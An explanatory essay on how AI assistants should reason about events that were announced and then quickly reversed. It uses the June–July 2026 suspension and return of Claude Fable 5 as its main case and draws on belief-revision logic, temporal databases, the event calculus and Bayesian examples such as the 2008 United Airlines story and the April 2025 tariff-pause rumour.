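# How AI assistants should reason about events that were announced and then quickly reversed

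## How an assistant learns of a recent event

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is built on a large language model trained on a very large body of text. Training stops at some date, so to answer questions about later events, the assistant has to fetch new pages, usually through a web search, and combine their contents with what the model learned in training.

Learning of a recent event is harder when somebody announces something and then undoes it within days or weeks. A reversal is any later act that undoes an announced decision or event, such as a government lifting an order, a company pulling a product, or a journal withdrawing a result. The original announcement usually stays online alongside news of the reversal, and a search can return either or both. A good answer then has to include both what happened and what holds now.

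### The case of Claude Fable 5

The events around Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are a convenient example because they include two reversals in just over three weeks. Anthropic, an American company, released the language model to the general public on Tuesday 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the launch that afternoon. A small group of organisations that defend computer systems received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

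Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Export controls are legal limits on passing goods or technology to foreigners. This directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, but according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute that evening, and it logged the first failure at 9:59 pm Eastern, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

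The government had acted on a report in which Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for a set of US organisations. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

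Some reports date the lifting to Wednesday, 1 July. This mistake is easy to make because Anthropic announced the news late on Tuesday, many articles about it are dated Wednesday, and access also returned that day.

Many reports also called the suspension a "ban". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* uses the word in its subheading, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, uses it for the order against foreign nationals. Using "ban" for the whole affair conflates the government's order, which barred foreigners, with Anthropic's shutdown of the model for everyone else. A user who asks whether the United States banned Fable 5 needs an answer that distinguishes the two.

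### What the model holds before any search

Suppose a user asks, "Can I use Claude Fable 5?" Before searching, the assistant has only the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This knowledge ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

A model is often used long after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Fable 5 and August 2025 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5's training data stopped about five months before its launch, so the data could not have included the suspension. Training takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power, so developers do not update models continuously, as Stuff's *Here’s the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things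 wrong* explains. Adding new data to a finished model can also damage what it learned earlier, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025).

A model's knowledge tends to thin out before its training cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, which models had to answer without any documents. Where accuracy fell significantly over time, the researchers fitted a curve that starts high, slopes down and levels off, and they dated the start and end of the decline. For a similar reason, some developers publish both the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable and the later date when its training data ends. A model's knowledge may also run a few months past the stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

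A quick reversal can fall in the period when a model's training data tapers off. A model whose data ended around 20 June 2026 could have learned that Fable 5 was suspended but not that it returned. It would then give a detailed and confident account that was wrong from 1 July onward. This could well happen, because Anthropic's overview of current models lists June 2026, apparently as the knowledge cutoff, for four of them.

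### The system prompt and today's date

The model receives a system prompt before the user's question. In it, the developer sets out how the assistant should behave and supplies facts that training could not. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps include one at the start of every conversation. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic publishes in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the end of May 2026 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and has a slot for the current date and time. Anthropic asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone on the current date, and has added a short notice about the Fable 5 events.

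Developers sometimes add a fact to the prompt because the model gets it wrong otherwise. Willison found that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to name Donald Trump as the current US president. The model's training data ended too early to settle who was president, and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020, so it would deny that he was in office.

Anthropic's system prompts apply to its own apps but not to its API, so developers who build products on its models through the API have to supply the date themselves. Without a date, the model falls back on its training, and its implicit present is close to its training cutoff. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this implicit present through verb tense. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and checked whether the likelier next word was a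 past-tense verb or a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense was not the likelier continuation as the model's current year. Across 13 models without instruction training, this year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average.

They then tried to move it by writing a different current year into the system prompt. One small model, which they had trained with prompts of this kind, gave the new year correctly when asked in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its verb tenses matched that year in 1.7%. The gap was smaller in some larger models. The largest Qwen 3.5 model tested gave the right year every time, and its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases.

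These models are small compared with commercial assistants, and choosing between "was" and "will" after a bare phrase is very different from answering a question about the news. Still, the result helps explain how an assistant can state today's date correctly and then write its answer as though it were still the cutoff date. Asked about Fable 5, such an assistant might put the wrong year in a search query, or treat a genuine report from June 2026 as a mistake or fiction.

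### The decision to search, and what comes back

Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. In many assistants, the model decides whether to retrieve. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists cases in which Claude searches, such as questions about recent news, current prices, and products or people whose situation might have changed. Claude answers directly for mathematics, established facts and creative writing. The user may have search turned off, and a developer can limit the number of searches.

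An assistant may fail to search when a question depends on the date but contains no time word. "Was Fable 5 suspended this week?" plainly calls for a search. "Can I use Claude Fable 5?" depends just as much on the date but does not look like a news question, and *LLMLagBench* warns that models with search may fail to recognise questions that are only implicitly time-sensitive. Without a search, the model answers from what it learned in training, which does not include the product if its cutoff was in January.

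If the model searches, it receives a list of results. In Anthropic's tool, each result has an address, a title, text from the page and a single date, which Anthropic defines as the time the site was last updated. That may not be the day the author wrote the text, let alone the day of the event. For example, a page from 9 June with a small change on 1 July may arrive with the July date. In newer versions of the tool, the model also writes code to filter the results before it reads them. This saves money, but a filter that looks for passages on availability might also discard a one-line notice at the top of the page.

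An article's text often gives the time of an event only relative to the article's own publication. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) places the launch "today", and Tom's Guide puts the suspension on "Friday". *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) covers the launch, the suspension and the return, and would be an ideal result for the Fable 5 question, but the visible dateline in one copy reads "14 hours ago". The exact publication time is in the page's metadata, which browsers do not display.

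### Updates, corrections and retractions

Publishers change pages after posting them and mark the changes in different ways. An update adds later developments, a correction fixes an error in the text, and a retraction withdraws a statement or a whole article because it was wrong. How much the assistant learns about a change depends largely on where the publisher put the note describing it.

By 13 June, Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), showed its original text along with two added notes. A note at the top, dated 12 June, announced the suspension. Far below, the original text still read "Claude Fable 5 is available everywhere today." An edit note of 9 June at the foot, which probably nobody would see, concerned the credit for some research material. An excerpt from the top of the page gives the right answer for 13 June, but an excerpt from the section on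 availability gives the opposite.

After the models returned, Anthropic put a second note above the first. In a plain-text copy of the later version, the note that the models are available appears next to the note that access is suspended, and neither has a date. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has the same problem, with "access unavailable" directly beneath the news that access has been restored. Both pages list the newest item first, but a reader has to guess the order.

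The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) ends in "(3)", apparently a count of updates, though the page does not explain it. The metadata of *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) list the time of publication and the time of the last change in separate fields. An assistant needs to distinguish these two times, but it cannot do so if its tool passes on only one date per page.

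### The same question on three days

Nobody recorded how search engines ranked these pages in June and July 2026. Their dates do show what a search could have found.

| Day of search | Pages available | Position on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Launch reports by Nolan and Axios; the launch post by Anthropic | Fable 5 open to the public |
| 20 June | All of the above, with a suspension note on the launch post; the 12 June statement by Anthropic; reports by Moon, Bloomberg and Tom's Guide | Both models off for everyone |
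| 2 July | All of the above; the redeployment statement by Anthropic; reports by Bove, Sobhan and Schenck | Fable 5 back worldwide; Mythos 5 for approved organisations only |

On 11 June, any of the pages would give a correct answer. By 20 June the launch reports had become outdated documents, meaning pages that were correct when written but that later events have made wrong. The search of 2 July is the hardest because two sets of outdated documents now appear alongside the current ones. A copy of the Tom's Guide article from 3 July still says that Fable 5 has been suspended since "Friday". On 17 August, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, still opened with the suspension. If a page like this ranks first and the assistant reads no further, the user gets a wrong answer from reporting that was accurate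 when published. Even the best source, Anthropic's redeployment statement, needs some care. It is dated 30 June and says Fable 5 will return "tomorrow", and only a box added at the top on 1 July confirms that it did.

Reading several pages also carries a risk, because they differ in the details. The controls lasted 18 days, which Bove rounded to two weeks and Sobhan to about three. Tom's Guide attributed the directive to the White House, while a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department. The approval of 26 June covered more than 100 companies and agencies in Bove's account and a small group of cybersecurity firms in Sobhan's. An assistant that carelessly merges these accounts could report that the White House banned Fable 5 for three weeks and then restored it to 100 American organisations. Every part of that sentence has a source, but the 100 organisations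 received Mythos 5, and Fable 5 came back for everyone.

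## The difference between an event that never happened and one that was reversed

In June 2026 a small trade site, Tech Jacks Solutions, reported that Anthropic had restored the Fable 5 API on 19 June. The story included new benchmark scores and advice for developers, but Anthropic had not announced a return. On 22 June the site replaced the story with *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored*, noting that Anthropic's status page still listed the model as suspended. Fable 5 did come back nine days later.

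A search in July could return that note beside the genuine news. The suspension of 12 June happened and then ended, but the return of 19 June never happened. An assistant that treats both as "no longer true" will eventually deny an event that happened or report one that didn't. Between 1985 and 1991, logicians and database researchers worked out most of this distinction.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

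Most formal work on belief change starts from the AGM model, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, which is quite close to the problem of a rescinded order.

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows from it. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains that the philosopher Isaac Levi, who laid much of the groundwork for AGM in the 1970s, read K as what a person is committed to believing.

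Three operations change a belief set K. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and keeps everything already in K, so the result is everything that follows from K and p together. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Contraction can require a choice between beliefs that logic alone does not settle. Suppose K contains "Fable 5 is on general release" and "subscribers can use any model on general release", and therefore also "subscribers can use Fable 5". Giving up the conclusion means dropping at least one of the premises. In AGM, one finds the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, picks the best of them, and keeps what the chosen subsets have in common. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by their value for inquiry, which favors general laws over single facts. On that ranking, one keeps the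 rule about subscribers and drops the claim about Fable 5.

Revision then needs no new machinery. One first removes the negation of p and then adds p, a recipe that logicians call the Levi identity:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The difference between contraction and revision matters when somebody withdraws a result. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 preprints about 372 mathematics problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error. A sign error can invalidate a proof without making the theorem false. Someone who believed one of those theorems only because of its preprint should contract, and go back to having no opinion. Revising to "the theorem is false" would take a disproof. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) relies on the same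 principle, that withdrawing a statement does not assert its opposite, in its experiments on language models.

The AGM rule of Recovery fits reversals badly. It says that anyone who gives up a belief and later adds it back regains every belief they started with. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source then confirms that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though the only evidence for that was the novel.

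The Tech Jacks story has the same structure. If an assistant believed it, dropped it on 22 June, and learned on 1 July that Fable 5 was back, then under Recovery it would also regain its belief in the benchmark scores from the withdrawn story. This is partly because "Fable 5 is back" has no date. AGM doesn't explicitly represent time, so it cannot distinguish a return on 19 June from one on 1 July.

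### A mistaken belief and a changed world

In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that no single set of rules for changing beliefs would suit every application. Their paper, *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, appeared the next year in a collection that Gärdenfors edited. They kept the word "revision" for new information about a world that has stayed the same, and used "update" for bringing a knowledge base into line with a world that has changed. One of their examples of an update is a database instruction to raise Joe's salary by 5%, where the old figure was correct until the raise.

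Revision and update can give different answers to the same piece of news. Katsuno and Mendelzon showed this with an example in which a table holds either a book or a magazine, and a robot makes sure the book is on the floor. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through the logic, which is easy to apply to a government order.

Suppose a ministry has restricted exactly one of two products, A and B, and the first report does not make clear which. News then arrives that B is not restricted.

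Revising means keeping the possibilities that fit the news and discarding the rest. Only one possibility remains, and in it A is restricted. This conclusion is right if the ministry was clarifying what its order had covered all along.

Updating takes each possibility separately and changes it just enough to make B free. If A was the restricted product, nothing needs to change. If B was, both products are now free. After the update, then, A may or may not be restricted. This is the right answer if the ministry has announced that B is free from today, whatever the order covered before. Revising would be a mistake here, because it could lead to the conclusion that A is restricted when nobody ordered that. In the original example, the same mistake is to conclude that the magazine must be on the table because the robot has put the book on the floor.

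In symbols, write [K] for the possible worlds that fit K, and [p] for the worlds in which p is true. Revision uses one ranking of worlds, by how plausible they are given K as a whole. Update uses a separate ranking for each world w in [K] and pools the results:

[K * p] = min([p], ≤K)

[K ◇ p] = the union, over every w in [K], of min([p], ≤w)

Here "min" picks out the top-ranked worlds in which p is true, so the result depends heavily on the rankings. Aravanis proved that Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules allow some very odd rankings, under which update gives the same silly answer as revision and freeing B restricts A. The proposed remedy is an extra axiom that lets news change only the part of a world it concerns.

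Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* (2007) raises a more serious objection. In its example, either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then someone sees Bob walk out, so the office must now be empty. Update cannot reach that conclusion, because it handles each possibility separately and never uses the news to rule out a possibility about the past. Update has the same problem with the ministry's order if the news is that the ministry has lifted its restriction on B. A ministry can lift only a restriction that exists, so the order must have covered B, and A was free all along.

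Each of the following announcements implies that B is free today, yet they have different consequences for A.

| Announcement by the ministry | Restriction on A today |
|---|---|
| "Our order never covered B." | In force |
| "Whatever our order covered, B is free from today." | Unknown |
| "We have lifted our restriction on B." | None, and there never was one |

According to Lang, an update describes an action rather than an observation, like sending a robot to make something true without hearing back about what it found. An assistant reading the news changes nothing and has only reports to go on, so revision with dated statements is a better model of how it learns about reversals. Lang points out that revision can handle many changing worlds once every statement has a date. "Fable 5 was available on 11 June" and "Fable 5 was unavailable on 20 June" do not conflict, so the assistant can keep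 both. Rules of persistence, which assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them, connect one date to the next.

### Valid time and record time

Each statement needs more than one date. Snodgrass and Ahn (1985), in *A taxonomy of time databases*, tried to clear up a confusion among database researchers by separating three kinds of time. Valid time is the period during which a fact holds in the world. Record time, which they called transaction time, is when the database stores the fact. User-defined time covers dates that the system stores but does not reason about.

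*A logical framework for temporal deductive databases* (Sripada, 1988) explains what goes wrong when a database lacks either record time or valid time. With record time alone, users can go back to an earlier state of the database but cannot correct errors in it. With valid time alone, they can correct its history of the world but cannot find out what the database contained before the correction. A database with both can show, for example, what Mary's rank was on 5 January according to the records of 10 January.

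Sripada's main example is a lecturer called John. An entry made on 3 January gives his hiring date as 1 January, and an entry made on 8 January corrects this to 5 January. The records as they stood on 4 January therefore show that John was a lecturer on 2 January, but those of 9 January show that he wasn't. If the university later promotes him to professor, his current rank changes, but the answer for 2 January stays the same.

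A correction changes answers about the past, while an ordinary reversal changes only answers about the present. Yadav (2026) notes in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that SQL:2011, a version of the standard database language, added support for tracking both when a fact was true and when it was recorded.

### The Fable 5 suspension as a record of events

Sripada built on the event calculus, a method for working out what holds at a given time from a list of events. *A Logic-based Calculus of Events* (Kowalski and Sergot, 1986) introduced it. Each type of event has rules for which states it starts and ends. For example, hiring Mary as a lecturer starts a period in which she is a lecturer, and promoting her ends that period and starts one in which she is a professor. A state holds on a given day if the day falls within one of its periods. When a state ends, it is enough to add the event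 that ended it, without deleting anything.

Events can also enter the record in any order. In Kowalski and Sergot's example, the news that Mary left as a professor arrives before the news of her promotion, and the rules still put the periods in the right sequence. This suits web search, which may well return a report that an order was lifted ahead of the report that it was issued.

Written this way, the Fable 5 affair has five events.

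| Event | Date in 2026 | State it starts | State it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 9 June | Public access | – |
| US government issues its directive | 12 June | Export controls | – |
| Anthropic switches Fable 5 off | 12 June | Suspension | Public access |
| Commerce Department lifts the controls | 30 June | – | Export controls |
| Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 1 July | Public access | Suspension |

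Mythos 5, which returned only to approved organisations, would need a table of its own.

If a user asks whether the suspension happened, the answer is yes, because it is on record, even though access returned on 1 July. If the user asks whether the suspension is in force today, the answer is no, because it ended on that date. If the user asks whether it was in force on 20 June, the answer is yes, even if they ask in December, because the suspension had started by that day and had not yet ended.

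The same three answers apply to the export controls, but the controls ended a day earlier than the Fable 5 shutdown. For some hours, the controls were gone while Fable 5 was still off. Treating both as a single "ban" would give a wrong answer for the evening of 30 June.

The "no" for today also assumes that whatever the event calculus cannot show is false, which logicians call negation as failure. If the record contains no second suspension, we conclude that there was none. A new event can overturn such a conclusion. On 20 June the record had no end to the suspension, so it would have implied that Fable 5 would still be off on 5 July. Once the event of 1 July is added, that conclusion no longer follows, and nobody has to delete it.

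This works well only if the record is complete. Kowalski and Sergot describe a record in which a university hires Jack as a professor twice, with no departure in between, so something unreported must have ended the first appointment. An assistant that finds only the launch of 9 June and an article about Fable 5 "returning" on 1 July can draw the same kind of inference. Fable 5 must have become unavailable between those dates, and a second search would probably turn up the date.

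The false story of 19 June needs different treatment. Someone who trusted it would have recorded that the suspension ended that day, and the record would be wrong about 20 June. Adding a new suspension on 22 June would not help, because nothing happened to Fable 5 that day. The record of the earlier days has to change. Sripada adds a relation for this, Revises(e, e′), which lets a later entry override an earlier one while both stay in the database. In Sripada's example, the later entry supplies a better date. Tech Jacks Solutions had no better date, so its correction would have to override the old event without replacing it.

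Even a careful correction can leave part of an error in place. Tech Jacks Solutions corrected another brief, which had said that the two models returned on 18 June with checks on users' nationality. The corrected version, dated 22 June, still says the shutdown lasted six days, which matches the false return date, although the same page describes both models as offline.

### Five statuses and how to report them

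A false report and a retraction both involve an error, but a retraction concerns something that somebody actually published. OpenAI did post the three preprints, though the mathematics in them was flawed.

A cancellation comes before the plan takes effect. On 23 September 2022 the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced that the government would abolish the 45% rate of income tax on high earners from the following April. After protests, including some from his own party's MPs, he dropped the plan on 3 October. The summary "The government brought back the 45% rate" would wrongly suggest that the rate had gone. Sripada's framework handles this easily because it accepts entries about the future, and a later entry can override one before its date arrives.

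A rescission ends a decision that had already taken effect. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted against it about two and a half hours later, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court found that the declaration had violated the constitution and removed Yoon from office, but South Korea had still been under martial law on the night of the declaration.

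An annulment is an unusual case because it changes the legal past. In September 2019 the British government prorogued Parliament, ending the session and sending members home. On 24 September the UK Supreme Court ruled the prorogation void, so in law the session had never ended. The Speaker of the House of Commons then had the official journal changed to record an adjournment instead. One act that had received royal assent during the prorogation ceremony had to receive it again.

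On 16 September 2019, Parliament was regarded as prorogued. Since the court's ruling, the legal position has been that it was not prorogued that day, but no ruling could change the fact that members did not sit. Sripada gives a milder example from British nationality law, under which a person can become a citizen with effect from birth. A database that records both the date a status applies to and the date it was recorded can keep the status officials recognised at the time alongside the one the law now assigns to the same date.

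| Status | Did it ever hold? | Case | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | No | Return of Fable 5 on 19 June 2026 | "Fable 5 did not come back on 19 June, and the site that reported this withdrew its story." |
| Retraction | The publication was real, but the claimed proof failed | Three OpenAI preprints, October 2026 | "OpenAI posted the three preprints on 6 October and withdrew them the next day because of a sign error." |
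| Cancellation | There was a plan, but it never took effect | Abolition of the UK's 45% tax rate, autumn 2022 | "The UK government announced on 23 September 2022 that it would abolish the 45% tax rate, but dropped the plan ten days later, before it took effect." |
| Rescission | Yes, until its end | Martial law in South Korea, December 2024 | "President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and lifted it about six hours later." |
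| Annulment | In practice yes, in law no | Prorogation of the UK Parliament, September 2019 | "The government prorogued Parliament, but the Supreme Court later ruled the prorogation void from the start." |

Most of these sentences name who acted and when, without describing the outcome in a single word such as "reversed". The same form works for the Fable 5 suspension, which was also a rescission.

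### How much a reversal covers

Correctly describing an event as reversed can still mislead if the description doesn't specify what was reversed. On 27 January 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending for the president, told agencies in a memo to pause a wide range of grants and loans. A federal judge temporarily blocked part of the pause the next day, and on 29 January the budget office rescinded the memo. Many people took this as the end of the freeze. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, then wrote on X, "This is NOT a rescission of the federal funding freeze." According to Leavitt, the budget office had rescinded only the memo, and the president's executive orders on funding remained in force.

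The sentence "The White House reversed the funding freeze" was wrong, or at least disputed, even though the budget office had rescinded its memo. A better sentence would be: "The budget office rescinded its memo on 29 January, but the White House said that the freeze on funding continued." In the event calculus, the memo and the freeze are separate states, so ending the memo did not necessarily end the freeze.

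Scope matters in the other cases too. OpenAI withdrew three preprints and left the other 719 in place. The directive of 12 June covered two models, and Anthropic said that day that its other models would stay available. An assistant that reported "OpenAI retracted its mathematics results" or "the government shut down Claude" would be roughly right about the status but would greatly overstate how much was affected.

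### Where the formal accounts fall short

All of these systems work on information that somebody has already decided to accept. AGM makes this an explicit rule, called Success, which requires the belief set to contain p after revision by p. Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update include the same requirement. An assistant that followed these rules literally would have believed the story of 19 June as soon as it read it. Logicians have since studied operations that can reject new information or accept only part of it, such as selective revision, but these still need outside judgement about what deserves belief. Similarly, Sripada's Revises relation describes the effect of a correction only after someone has marked one entry as correcting another. Web pages rarely come with such a mark, and two pages that disagree may each look like a correction of the other.

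Reliable sources can also describe the same act in slightly different words. Anthropic wrote that the government had "lifted" the controls on Fable 5, while Bove reported that the government had "relaxed" them. In ordinary English, relaxed controls are still in force, so a program that turned each verb into an event would get different answers about whether the controls still applied. The wider reporting shows that "lifted" is correct here, but often the evidence is less clear.

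Sometimes the dispute is about whose act ended the event. After the South Korean assembly voted at about one in the morning, its Speaker, Woo Won-shik, declared martial law invalid. Yoon did not lift it until about half past four. Whether the country was under martial law at three o'clock depends on which of those acts ended it. The event calculus cannot be used to settle this without a rule, which constitutional lawyers have to supply.

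Officials may also have reasons to deny that they have reversed a decision, or to announce a reversal that changes little. Two days after the budget office rescinded its memo, a federal judge in Rhode Island, John McConnell, ordered the administration not to freeze funds to the states that had sued. The administration had argued that, with the memo gone, the court had nothing left to decide. McConnell pointed to Leavitt's post as evidence that the rescission had been in name only. Everyone agreed on the date of the rescission and the wording of the post, but not on whether the policy had ended. An assistant asked about the freeze that day could have stated the rescission, the post and the order as facts, but it would have had to attribute any claim about the freeze's status to the White House or the court.

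## How much weight a newer source deserves

When a later page reports that somebody has reversed a decision, an assistant should usually believe it. A short probability calculation shows how strongly, and gives a standard for judging what models do.

### A worked example

Suppose one page reports on Monday that a ministry has banned a product, and another reports on Thursday that the ministry has withdrawn the ban. On Friday a user asks whether the ban is in force. Four numbers determine the answer, and the values below are illustrative.

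- Pages like Monday's are right 98% of the time.
- The ministry withdraws 5% of its bans within days.
- If it has withdrawn a ban, a search finds a report of the withdrawal 90% of the time.
- If it has not, a search finds a false report of a withdrawal 1% of the time.

Of 10,000 hypothetical cases that begin with a page like Monday's, 200 involve no real ban. The ministry withdraws 490 of the other 9,800 bans and leaves 9,310 in force. A search finds a withdrawal report for 441 of the withdrawn bans, 93 of the bans still in force and 2 of the bans that never existed. The assistant therefore sees both pages in 536 cases. The ministry really did withdraw the ban in 441 of these, or 82%. The ban is still in force in another 17%, even though false withdrawal reports are rare.

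Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line:

P(withdrawn | both pages) = qrh / (qrh + (1 − qr)f)

Here q is the reliability of the Monday page, r is the share of bans the ministry withdraws, h is the chance of finding a true withdrawal report, and f is the chance of finding a false one. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter.

| Change to the example | Chance that the ministry withdrew the ban |
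|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| The ministry withdraws 1% of its bans | 47% |
| The ministry withdraws 20% of its bans | 96% |
| False withdrawal reports turn up 5% of the time | 48% |
| The Monday page is only 80% reliable | 79% |
| Another page independently reports the withdrawal | 99.8% |
| Another page copies the Thursday page | 82% |

The reliability of the Monday page makes little difference. A ministry can withdraw only a ban it has issued, so a believable report of the withdrawal also supports the report of the ban. If the Monday page is 80% reliable, the Thursday page raises the chance that there was a ban to 96%. A denial that the ministry had ever issued one would lower that chance.

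A page dated Friday might also describe the ban as in force, but an assistant can't tell from the date alone whether the page contains new reporting. If a reporter checked with the ministry that morning, the page might be 20 times as likely to appear with the ban in force as without it, which would raise the chance that the ban is in force from 17% to 81%. If the site only reposted Monday's text under a new date, the page is equally likely to appear whether or not the ban is in force, so the chance stays at 17%.

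### Why the newest page usually wins

The Monday page was written before any withdrawal could be reported, so the fact that it doesn't mention one is no evidence against it. Someone writing on Thursday can know about both the announcement and the withdrawal, which is why "believe the newest page" is usually a good rule. In the example, the odds are about 19 to 1 against a withdrawal before the Thursday page appears. That page's report is 90 times as likely if the withdrawal happened as if it didn't, so the odds become nearly 5 to 1 in favor. The rule fails when withdrawals are very rare, when the source is careless, or when the date on the page isn't the date the text was written.

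A wrong date caused a serious failure in September 2008. The Chicago Tribune had reported in December 2002 that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. Nearly six years later, a link to the article appeared among the most viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. Google (2008) explained that its crawler followed the link late on a Saturday evening and found only one date near the article, 7 September 2008. Google News then indexed the article under that date.

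On Monday 8 September an employee of a financial information company found the article while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to a Bloomberg service. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reports that United's shares fell from $11.85 to $3.00 within minutes and that the exchange halted trading. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16 am, but the shares still closed 11% below Friday's price. The article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, so anyone who compared that figure with the market price could have seen that it was old.

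### The tariff pause of April 2025

In April 2025, a false report of a tariff pause, its denial and the announcement of a real pause all came within three days. On 2 April, President Trump had announced a 10% tariff on imports from almost every country, with higher rates for dozens of them. On the morning of 7 April, a Fox News presenter asked Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett about a possible 90-day pause. Hassett answered that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide".

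Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, traced how a false report of a tariff pause became news. At 10:11 am an account on X with about 700 followers posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China. An account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim two minutes later. CNBC presenters mentioned it on air, and Reuters published a story based on CNBC's headline. By 10:33 the White House press secretary had called the claim "fake news". CNBC corrected itself and Reuters withdrew its story. Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, reported that the S&P 500 had in the meantime risen by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain.

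A reader that morning could have counted four reports of a possible pause. Suppose the reader had given the claim a 2% chance beforehand, and that each report was ten times as likely to appear if the claim was true as if it was false. Four independent reports would raise the chance to 99.5%, but a single report would raise it only to 17%. The true figure was much nearer to 17%, because Reuters relied on CNBC and CNBC was repeating a headline from social media. The larger X account had taken the rise in share prices as a sign that the headline was credible. But traders were already passing the headline around, so the rise was a reaction to the rumour, not independent evidence for it.

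On 8 April, Czopek rated the claim about Hassett false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and Jones (2025) debunked the rumour for Euronews. The next day Trump announced a 90-day pause. *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (Federal Register, 2025), the order he signed that day, suspended the higher country-specific rates from 10 April to 9 July and left a 10% tariff in their place. It excluded China and raised its rate from 84% to 125%. PBS reported that the S&P 500 again jumped by more than 7%, this time in response to a real announcement.

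An assistant following the rule "believe the newest page" would have misled a reader for roughly twenty minutes on 7 April, then given the right answer about the pause on each of the next two days. The rule does not settle whether the original rumour was true. Trump told reporters on 9 April that he had been thinking about a pause "over the last few days" (NPR, 2025), so he may have been considering one when the White House denied it on 7 April. But Hassett had not said so, and no pause was in force that day. In the previous section's terms, an assistant needs revision to correct the report about Hassett and an update to record the order of 9 April.

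The order did not settle the tariffs for long either. According to the White House's July *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump signed another order that changed the rates for certain countries. An April page that gives 10% as the current rate for all of those countries is therefore outdated too.

### When memory favours the older fact

A model may hold two versions of a fact before it reads any source, because its training data span many years. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied this using 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. The changes came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The researchers asked four small open models questions of the form "Who is the [role] of [organisation]?" and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new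 names.

Each of the four models gave the old name the higher probability in 53% to 54% of records. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a model with no information about either person would also do so about half the time. The researchers therefore kept only the records in which a model gave the new name a probability above about 5% per token (a token is a word or part of one) when the question included a suitable date. Between 28% and 66% of records met this threshold, depending on the model.

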